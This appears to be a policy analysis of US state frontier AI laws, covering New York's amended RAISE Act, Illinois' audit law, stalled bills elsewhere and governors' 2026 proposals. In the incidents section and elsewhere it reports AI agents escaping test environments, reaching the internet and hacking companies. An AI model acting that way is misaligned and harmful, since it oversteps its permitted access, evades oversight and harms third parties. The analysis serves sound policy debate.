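Hochul opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). For a time she treated it as her best offer, but the sponsors would not accept it. The two sides eventually settled on a version of SB 53 with some stronger clauses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amendment signed in March, put those terms into law.

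| | Passed in June 2025 | Deal of December 2025 | Amendment of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue test replaces the spending test | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Models posing unreasonable risk | No deployment | Ban dropped | No ban |
| Safety protocol | Publish and implement reasonable protections | Describe in detail how the company handles risks | The same, and comply with the published framework |
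| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office | Attorney general and a new office |

The amendment deleted both sentences that set a legal standard of safety. As under SB 53, a company could find that a model was dangerous, publish an accurate summary of that finding and release the model anyway, unless it had promised otherwise in its own framework. The attorney general can seek penalties for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and broken promises, but the amended article no longer provides for injunctions.

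The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events. The June text would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment copies California's narrower definition, which covers theft and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

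In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Developers would arguably have had to report some of these episodes under the June text, but they probably don't have to report most of them under the amended text, because nobody was hurt.

The new coverage test also leaves gaps. Route Fifty points out that many AI developers, including some in China, have large budgets and little revenue. The amendment still requires any developer above the computing threshold to publish a short report with each new model and to report incidents, but its main penalty clause applies only to large developers. Distilled models that fall below the computing threshold are no longer covered at all.

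### What New York gained

The final law is stronger than the June bill in some ways. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule the state accepts. These summaries could reveal dangers in unreleased models. The law also lowers the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, though the threshold now affects only what companies must describe and report.

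Large developers must also register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that lists their offices, main owners and contacts, and they must renew it at least every two years. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. The state cannot refuse a company on safety grounds, so registration is not a license. But the office will publish a list of companies that have filed, which will at least show who accepts that the law applies to them.

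The registrations go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new body in the Department of Financial Services funded by fees on large developers. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The choice of department may prove to be one of the better parts of the deal.

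DIGIT can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law, a broader power than California gave any agency under SB 53. The law specifically allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could, for example, ask for more information after an incident or have companies send it their frameworks directly. It probably could not bring back the ban by regulation, because the legislature repealed it and gave DIGIT power only to carry out the remaining duties. DIGIT's rules can therefore make disclosure more useful, but a safety standard would almost certainly need another statute.

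The public will see little of what DIGIT receives. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the office must send state leaders a yearly report with anonymized totals and any recommended changes to the law. It can also pass reports to other government bodies. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing them with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

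By early December 2026, New York had not yet enforced the RAISE Act. On September 21, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

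### The lobbying and the sponsors' choice

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists, arguing that companies needed uniform state rules, negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. In the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors claimed that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. The sponsors had an incentive to emphasize the opposition they faced, and total spending doesn't show which clauses the lobbying affected.

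*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) also concludes that pressure from technology companies led Hochul to soften the bill. They note that she pushed hard for lower penalties, but that an attempt to extend the reporting deadline to as many as 15 days failed. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result as a step away from "patchwork policy" and thanked the governor.

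Opponents also argued that the bill was too vague. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it left the attorney general to decide what an unreasonable risk was. Hochul similarly wrote in her approval memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair objection, since nobody had litigated the meaning of unreasonable risk for a frontier model. But courts often apply reasonableness standards to new technologies, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a risk was unreasonable. The deal also created an office, DIGIT, with the power to write rules. If vagueness had been the main problem, Hochul could have kept the ban and told DIGIT to define unreasonable risk.

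The sponsors accepted the deal because they thought it was better than the likely alternatives. MultiState reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill unless the legislature replaced its entire text with California's. The sponsors instead won the shorter deadline, a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, higher fines for repeat violations and the new office. Bores argued that they had shown "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes told reporters that New York had passed the strongest law in the country. His claim was defensible in December 2025 for incident reporting and oversight, but California had better whistleblower protections, and neither state required a model to be safe.

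President Trump had signed his executive order against state AI laws eight days before the deal. A veto would have looked like a victory for the order. This probably gave Hochul a reason to sign some version of the bill and helped the sponsors win their concessions, but it would not have helped them save the ban if she was determined to remove it.

### Industry pressure or alignment with California

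Hochul may have narrowed the RAISE Act because she gave in to the industry, or because she wanted New York and California to have the same rules. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* describes the amendment as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states adopt California's rules. Hochul praised the law for creating a unified benchmark among leading technology states.

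The governor had a respectable reason to align the RAISE Act with California's law, even if that meant giving up a strong clause, because alignment makes state authority easier to defend. The case for federal preemption rests largely on the claim that states will burden developers with conflicting laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, argue that this has not happened so far for frontier AI because the two laws are similar.

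The two explanations are hard to separate because the lobbyists asked for uniformity. The governor might have offered the text of SB 53 whether she was giving way to them or sincerely wanted matching laws.

Still, some details fit poorly with the idea that Hochul mainly wanted to match California's law. The final law has its own deadline, fees, registration system and regulator, so she accepted many differences from California. Those differences mostly create paperwork. The amendments removed the ban, which could have stopped a company from releasing a product. Yet the ban would not have conflicted with California's law, because a developer can comply with both a disclosure rule and a ban. It is quite possible, though, that Hochul wanted no differences at all and conceded the minor ones to get a deal.

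Phillips-Robins and Singer think that she probably chose the SB 53 model because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. That seems the better reading of why the ban went, while California's law explains what replaced it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a few records could change the picture:

- The dates of Hochul's first objections would help. If her staff opposed the ban in June 2025, before California had settled on SB 53, the wish to match an enacted law cannot have been the original reason.
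- Drafts, meeting records and itemized lobbying reports could show whether her changes followed requests from particular companies.
- Her response to a stricter California law would be the best test. If California enacts the mandatory standards that Newsom proposed in 2026, a governor who values alignment should want to follow. One who mainly fears the industry should resist, unless the politics have changed.

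In September 2026 Hochul said New York might explore an AI "kill switch", which Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls a significant about-face. It is unclear whether Newsom's proposals or a run of alarming incidents prompted the change, because she spoke after both.

The answer affects how much safety advocates can gain from state authority. If New York follows California, one strong California law could raise the standard in both states, so preemption would deprive advocates of more than California's law alone. If industry pressure is the main constraint, advocates would have to overcome it separately in each state.

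### The same outcome in two states

California and New York legislators both passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and in both states a Democratic governor stopped it. New York's case weakens the theory that the obstacle was peculiar to California. Hochul removed the ban even though she had less reason than Newsom to fear that developers would move away, because the RAISE Act applies to models deployed in New York wherever the company is based. A company could have threatened to withhold its models from New Yorkers, but it would have given up a very large market.

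The cases aren't independent, however. SB 53 exists in its present form largely because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it gave Hochul an alternative that another large Democratic state had already enacted. Without SB 53, she would have had to draft her own compromise or veto a popular idea. Newsom's 2024 veto therefore probably made the weaker outcome in New York more likely.

New York's legislature was also less ambitious than California's. California legislators kept a substantive audit requirement in SB 1047 through the final vote, while New York's dropped theirs three days before passage. New York sponsors know the governor may demand chapter amendments, so they have a reason to pass more than they expect to keep. The June text is therefore good evidence that a majority would vote for a ban on unsafe releases, but weaker evidence that they expected it to become law.

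## Illinois, other legislatures and coordination between states

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat like Newsom and Hochul, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which went further than any frontier bill either of them had accepted. It includes an audit requirement like those that legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped a year earlier. The bill contained no duty of care and no ban on unsafe releases, so we don't know whether Pritzker would have accepted either.

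### How SB 315 passed

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill began in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "BUSINESS-TECH" and sat idle for about a year. It moved quickly after Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. The Republican leaders of both chambers cosponsored it.

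The bill passed easily partly because the leading developers didn't fight it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. An OpenAI representative had told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks". But a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them.

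OpenAI endorsed SB 315, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it also proposed a federal framework under which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The endorsement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can accept that bill, but not that it would accept a stricter one.

The timing probably helped too. Anthropic had announced Mythos a month before the amendments, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to the model at the signing. He also said people had already used AI to attack a municipal water utility.

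### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one. Auditors must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can still hire a different auditor the next year.

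Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, but the company may require them to read the documents on its premises and may restrict their notes. Their report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's main section, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including how much authority it gives the senior staff responsible. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy.

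The audited section covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and the honesty of the company's public statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't directly check whether a company has reported its incidents.

Because this is a compliance audit, it doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the next step would be having outside evaluators judge whether a model is ready for release. TechNet's objection looks overstated, because confirming that a company kept its promises takes much less judgment than deciding whether a model is safe, although reviewing internal controls does require some judgment.

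Under SB 315, an unfavorable audit does not stop a release and is not itself a violation. But a company that breaks its own framework does violate the law, and the attorney general could use the auditor's findings to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties. The audit improves on disclosure because an independent person with access to the underlying records has to certify what the company did, but SB 315 is still on the third rung of the ladder.

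The duty to publish a framework, like the audit duty, begins in 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The framework delay matters little because California already requires frameworks, but the audit delay is more serious for anyone weighing a preemption trade. Congress has all of 2027 to displace the only enacted audit duty before any auditor has reported.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state act, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. California's equivalent clause requires only comparable incident reporting. The Illinois clause can't prevent Congress from preempting the act, but it is a sensible minimum for advocates to seek in return for preemption.

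### Frontier bills in other states

Frontier safety is a small part of state legislators' work on AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified 2.9 percent of the state AI bills it charted for 2025 as concerning frontier or foundation models. In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by Engine, a group that represents startups. Close to 100 of those bills concerned chatbots, and at least a dozen of the chatbot bills became law.

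Still, interest in frontier rules spread. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) found frontier bills early in 2026 in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Connecticut added frontier provisions to a broader bill.

| Bill | Party | Strongest frontier duty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Republican sponsor | Annual outside audit of compliance with the law and the developer's own protocol | In early stages in June 2026; not law by late October |
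| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Democratic-led legislature | Disclosure, in California's words | In early stages in June 2026; not law by late October |
| Utah HB 286 | Republican sponsor | Published safety and child-protection plans, with whistleblower protection | Set aside in the House without a final vote |
| Tennessee SB 2171 and HB 1898 | Republican sponsor in the Senate | Published plans, including one for protecting children | Senate sponsor backed removing the frontier rules |
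| Nebraska LB 1083 | Republican-led effort | Published plans, including one for protecting children | Stalled or cut back; no frontier law |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Democratic sponsor | Frontier rules within a broader AI law | Enacted |

Michigan's bill is the most ambitious of the group. Representative Sarah Lightner introduced it in June 2025, almost a year before Illinois legislators took up SB 315. It would apply to developers that have spent over $100 million on training in a year and over $5 million on a single model, so it could cover cheaper models than the enacted laws do. But it leaves incident reporting to the developer's discretion. In June 2026, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the bill as not close to final approval and said it might lose its audit clause.

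Connecticut's law, SB 5, is hard to classify. It covers frontier models along with chatbots, employment and the labeling of AI content, but lists of frontier safety laws usually leave it out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of this kind, and in October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named the same three states. LexBlog reported that Governor Ned Lamont planned to sign SB 5 although he had opposed earlier AI bills.

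The count depends on what qualifies as a frontier safety bill. If we count only the main bills devoted to the subject, legislators in eight states have introduced nine since 2024: two in California and one each in New York, Illinois, Michigan, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Legislatures passed four, and governors signed three. Of those three laws, only the one in Illinois goes beyond disclosure, and none sets a legal standard of safety. Including Connecticut's broader bill brings the totals to ten introduced, five passed and four enacted.

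Counting every duplicate and omnibus bill would raise the number of introductions. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* lists several more frontier bills in Illinois and others in Virginia and Vermont. One of the Illinois bills, SB 3261, also required an outside auditor, so Illinois legislators had proposed audits before SB 315 took its final form.

The Massachusetts legislature has a large Democratic majority, its frontier AI bill reproduced a text that California had already enacted, and the White House is not known to have intervened. The bill still hadn't become law by the autumn. Most bills in state legislatures die without powerful opponents having to block them, so lobbying or federal threats should not be assumed to explain every missing frontier law.

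Another Virginia law, HB 797, may matter more in the longer run. Enacted in 2026, it directs a legislative commission to study whether independent verification organizations could assess AI systems against best-practice standards. The study imposes no duty on developers, but it could lead to a requirement for audits against an outside standard, which Illinois didn't enact.

### Where the White House intervened

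Utah offers the clearest case of federal pressure stopping a state frontier bill. On February 12, 2026, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) told the state's lawmakers in a single sentence that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", but gave no reasons. Within days, the Republican majority leader in the Utah House moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House speaker promised further study and said he understood the administration's concerns. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, blamed the memo for the bill's failure.

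The order of events and the speaker's remark support Fiefia's account, although a sponsor has an obvious reason to blame outsiders for a defeat and the bill might have failed anyway.

A Tennessee bill lost its frontier rules under pressure. Senator Ken Yager presented SB 2171 to a committee in March as a child safety measure, with rules for frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that a Tennessee senator acknowledged on the Senate floor that the White House had called and asked him to strike several provisions from his child safety and transparency bill.

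White House officials also pressed Nebraska lawmakers to change their bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). PYMNTS reported that the Wall Street Journal had counted at least six Republican-controlled states where the White House had lobbied against AI bills: Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. Some of these bills had little to do with frontier models. Missouri's would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused, and opponents warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband money. Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations* notes that Louisiana lawmakers shelved several AI bills around the time of the White House's contacts.

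Federal pressure does not explain every stalled bill in these states. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted several AI laws, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state's House speaker preferred to let federal regulators take the lead. Some Republican legislators also objected to the pressure. On March 3, more than 50 of them from 22 states wrote to President Trump asking him to ease it on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

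All six states on the Journal's list have Republican legislatures, where the White House can threaten a sponsor's standing in the party as well as the state's federal funds. Democratic sponsors in Illinois had less to fear from the White House, and Pritzker used the signing to accuse Congress and the president of being captive to special interests. The record since late 2025 therefore probably understates what Republican states would do without federal pressure. However, the additional laws would mostly be disclosure laws. The frontier duties in the Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska bills were chiefly to publish plans, and none of the three bills would have set a legal standard for catastrophic risk.

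The Tennessee amendment also bears out part of Leicht's forecast that allies of safety advocates would drop the frontier clauses when a deal required it. The December executive order exempts child safety laws, so a sponsor whose bill covers both child safety and frontier AI can easily concede the frontier clauses.

States are willing to restrict AI developers severely when the subject is children or companionship. By Engine's account, Tennessee enacted a separate law in 2026, SB 1493, that makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support and lets courts order offending models shut down or retrained. The legislature that wouldn't keep a frontier disclosure rule thus accepted a form of the top rung of the ladder for a different harm. A general reluctance to tell AI companies what they may build therefore can't be what holds back frontier mandates in such a state.

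### How states coordinate

States coordinate on frontier AI mainly by copying one another's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer showed in February 2026 that New York took most of its legislative findings and several key definitions directly from California's SB 53. Illinois then adopted the same structure. Bullock finds that parts of the federal Great American AI Act also repeat SB 53 almost word for word.

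A fairly small group of people is behind the copying. CSIS reports that leading state lawmakers have coordinated their bills, that many of the same civil society organizations worked on them, sometimes with the same philanthropic funding, and that the same few developers commented on each bill. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, cowrote the report that Newsom commissioned and also helped lead a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

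Legislators have also organized more formally through a multistate working group on AI, which can share a draft bill with many states at once but can't ensure that it becomes law. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic bias grew out of this group. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that several other states considered similar bills, but Virginia's governor vetoed one and Texas narrowed another until little remained. Colorado then replaced its own law in 2026.

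Joint letters serve mostly to defend state authority. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the Republican legislators later made a similar appeal to Trump over Utah. Such letters show that officials in both parties want to keep this authority, but signing them doesn't commit anyone to using it for frontier safety.

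States have not formed an interstate compact, a binding agreement between states, on frontier AI. Without one, a state can adopt stricter rules but can't count on others to follow. States can also coordinate more loosely, by passing laws that take effect only if enough other states pass similar ones. Connecticut and Maine had already passed such laws on labeling genetically modified food when Vermont required labels in 2014. A state worried about acting alone could attach the same condition to a release standard or a duty of care, though no frontier bill described here does so.

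### Protection from preemption and a limit on ambition

Illinois adopted the shared template, which further weakened the argument that developers face a patchwork of conflicting state laws. It also reserved frontier regulation to the state, so its cities can't add their own rules. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice.

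This defense works only for frontier rules. Engine complains that startups must follow a patchwork of laws on chatbots, health care and employment in a dozen states, and matching frontier laws do not solve that problem. A member of Congress who wants to help those startups may still propose a preemption clause that displaces the frontier laws too.

A state that departed from the template by enacting a strong frontier mandate could prompt industry to seek federal preemption, particularly if other states looked ready to copy it. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a similar reaction to Vermont's food labeling law. The food industry feared the law's spread more than the law itself, since about half the states were considering something similar. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state rules and substituted a far weaker standard.

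States that align their laws to avoid acting alone may settle for whatever the least demanding large state has accepted. Hochul, for example, offered SB 53 to New York's sponsors as a replacement for their bill. SB 53 itself might have been stronger, since CSIS notes that it gained an audit requirement in July 2025 that was gone from the final text. Copying also spreads defects, and Illinois has now repeated California's narrow definition of a reportable theft of model weights.

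OpenAI's federal proposal would make this informal limit a legal one. If Congress wrote the three state laws into federal law and preempted the states, no state could require more than the template that legislators had thought of as a starting point.

Illinois complicates this pessimistic account. Its legislators took definitions and whistleblower protections from California, and took from New York the shorter deadline for incident reports, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the registration system. They required registration to be renewed every year instead of every two, and added the audit. Each new state has kept most of the stricter procedural clauses available and added something, but none has gone further on the central question of how safe a model must be. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills it compared from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan,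 and none of the enacted laws restored the release ban that Hochul removed.

That pattern suggests that another two or three years of copying would produce better audits, faster reports and more agencies collecting them. A legal standard of safety would probably have to come from a state willing to depart from the template, as California would if it enacted the standards Newsom proposed in 2026.

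### How the forecasts of convergence held up

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment assessed state frontier AI legislation three times between July 2025 and February 2026. In July, Phillips-Robins and Singer found a common core of transparency rules in the California, New York and Michigan bills, but thought the bills differed enough that states might still produce the patchwork critics feared. In September, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the patchwork had not appeared and that the bills aimed at developers mostly concerned disclosure, though they identified New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases as a possible source of conflict. By February 2026, with that ban due to be removed, Phillips-Robins and Singer described "overwhelming convergence" between New York and California and asked whether other states would join.

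Events have mostly supported Fu and Phillips-Robins. Illinois joined within five months, and Colorado, which they considered closest to an outlier, gave up its broad law. But Utah and Michigan, where the February article noted similar bills, had not enacted them by the autumn, and the Illinois audit was a real departure from the earlier laws. "Convergence" describes the text of the enacted statutes better than the spread of regulation across the country.

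The Carnegie analysis also describes the laws that survived, and governors had much influence over which ones did. If Newsom and Hochul had accepted the release bans their legislatures passed, the analysis would have described two states with legal standards of safety, and possibly a dispute over whether those standards matched. The agreement among state laws in early 2026 is weak evidence of what legislatures wanted, and it could end quickly if the governor of one large state changed position.

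### The limits of a three-law comparison

CSIS is right that the heaviest state approaches failed and the moderate ones became law, but those failures resulted from decisions by two governors, Newsom and Hochul, both made before Mythos. No other governor has received a frontier bill containing a legal standard of safety.

Besides sharing text, advice and lobbying, the three states that enacted laws all had Democratic control of the legislature and the governor's office, and each has a market large enough that developers would be reluctant to leave it. A small state, or one with divided government, might behave differently.

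Illinois is the best evidence that the limit can move, since it passed an audit duty almost unanimously in 2026 after audit duties failed in two other states in 2025. But at least three other things were different. The models had become more alarming, two leading developers supported the bill, and Illinois, unlike California, is not home to the frontier industry. If alarm about the models explains the result, other states should now pass audit duties and perhaps stronger duties too. If the developers' support explains it, progress should stop at what they will accept. Michigan's bill could help show which explanation is right, but a better test would come if a legislature sent its governor another duty of care or release ban, this time over the developers' objections.

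## What governors proposed after the AI incidents of 2026

Newsom and Hochul had each kept a legal safety standard out of their state's law. In September 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents, both began talking about stronger rules. Newsom ordered his agencies to study mandatory verification and a shutdown mechanism, and in November he promoted recommendations that in some respects go further than SB 1047. Hochul said New York was also exploring shutdown powers. None of these ideas had become law by early December. These proposals are good evidence of what governors now want to propose but weaker evidence of what they would sign.

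### The incidents

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other websites and companies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases that the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9. In each, Anthropic had told its model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed his call. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

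### Newsom's September order

On September 18, Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). His 2024 veto message had cited a count of California's leading AI companies, then warned against curtailing innovation. The order cites the same count but claims that growth and "common sense regulations" are fully compatible. Newsom said he acted because people had apparently tried to use AI products to make bioweapons, and because AI agents had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He added that some company leaders were inviting stricter regulation.

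The order places no duty on developers. It sets 2027 deadlines for the Government Operations Agency to carry out two new auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. It also told the agency to advise Newsom by November 16 on whether certain changes to state law would be feasible and effective, including these four:

- requiring every large frontier developer to host an independent verification organization on site for periodic audits and evaluations
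- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, against standards that a verification organization considers adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would keep testing
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, so that it covers the recent cases

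The wider definition would cover loss of control even when no one is hurt, which SB 53 does not. Newsom's clearest reversal is on the kill switch. The expert report he commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 "steers clear" of that bill's shutdown requirement, according to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*. Fifteen months after the report, he was asking how to impose such a requirement.

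*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduces the four outside experts Newsom named to advise the agency. They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Newsom chose both the panel and its starting questions, so its support for his ideas adds little to the fact that he raised them. The final report is more interesting where it went beyond what he had asked.

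### The November recommendations

The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives the main proposals. A CalMatters story carried in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), gives more details. The proposals compare with SB 1047 as follows.

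| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, as courts would judge it | Baseline standards that the state sets for all AI developers |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit under binding state rules | Testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment |
| Releasing an unsafe model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent ban in the official summary |
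| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt its models | The same, and officials may order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that builds its successors | No specific rule | State may cap it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |

**Baseline standards.** Under the system outlined in Newsom's order, private verification organizations would decide which standards were adequate. The report gives that job to the state, which puts the proposal on the fourth rung of the ladder. Under SB 1047's duty of care, a developer would have known for certain what counted as reasonable only after a court ruled. An agency can instead write specific requirements in advance and revise them as models change, which answers the complaint about vagueness that Hochul and others made against the RAISE Act. But the protection would be only as good as the agency's standards, and developers would lobby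 over every one of them. A general duty of care, by contrast, applies even to dangers that no official has thought of yet.

The standards would cover all AI companies, which is consistent with one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 in 2024, that it ignored smaller models. Under the report's proposals, a company that spends heavily on AI research would also count as a large frontier developer, and so face the stricter rules, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed this proposal. Its statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a selection of favorable reactions.

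**Independent testing.** The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers could not pick their own. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. SB 1047 would have let developers choose their auditors, as the Illinois law does, so state assignment would improve on both.

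But it is only an option. Bullock praised the section on verification but pointed out that the report explicitly leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. Opponents would most want to weaken those clauses, because a bill could keep the phrase "mandatory independent testing" and still let companies choose lenient testers.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cloud. SB 1047 also included plans for CalCompute, but they depended on money from a future budget, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

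**Emergency shutdown.** Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models. If a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, officials could order an immediate shutdown. Such an order would be faster than the court injunction SB 1047 relied on, and this power belongs on the top rung of the ladder. Bullock had expected the kill switch to be "kind of silly" but found useful points in the report about how such powers should work. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, an order could not reach copies that other people have downloaded.

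The report addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposal would give the state standby authority to cap automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. Developers would meanwhile have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The proposal is more cautious than the ban Bullock described.

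*Newsom*, from the campaign site AI Special Session, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want an immediate cap because they expect the technology to move faster than the government and fear that if the state waits for clear danger, it will act too late. That is a serious objection to any standby power, because officials would have to recognize the risk, agree that it was material and act, while the companies best placed to measure it would have a strong reason to dispute it. But a legislature is much more likely to pass a standby power than an immediate limit on what the leading companies regard as their most valuable work.

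**Incident reports.** Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days that California's SB 53 normally allows or the 72 hours that New York and Illinois normally allow. The proposal's wider definition of a critical safety incident probably matters more than the deadline, because it could cover most of the summer's break-ins. The proposal would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom SB 53 left out, and to former employees.

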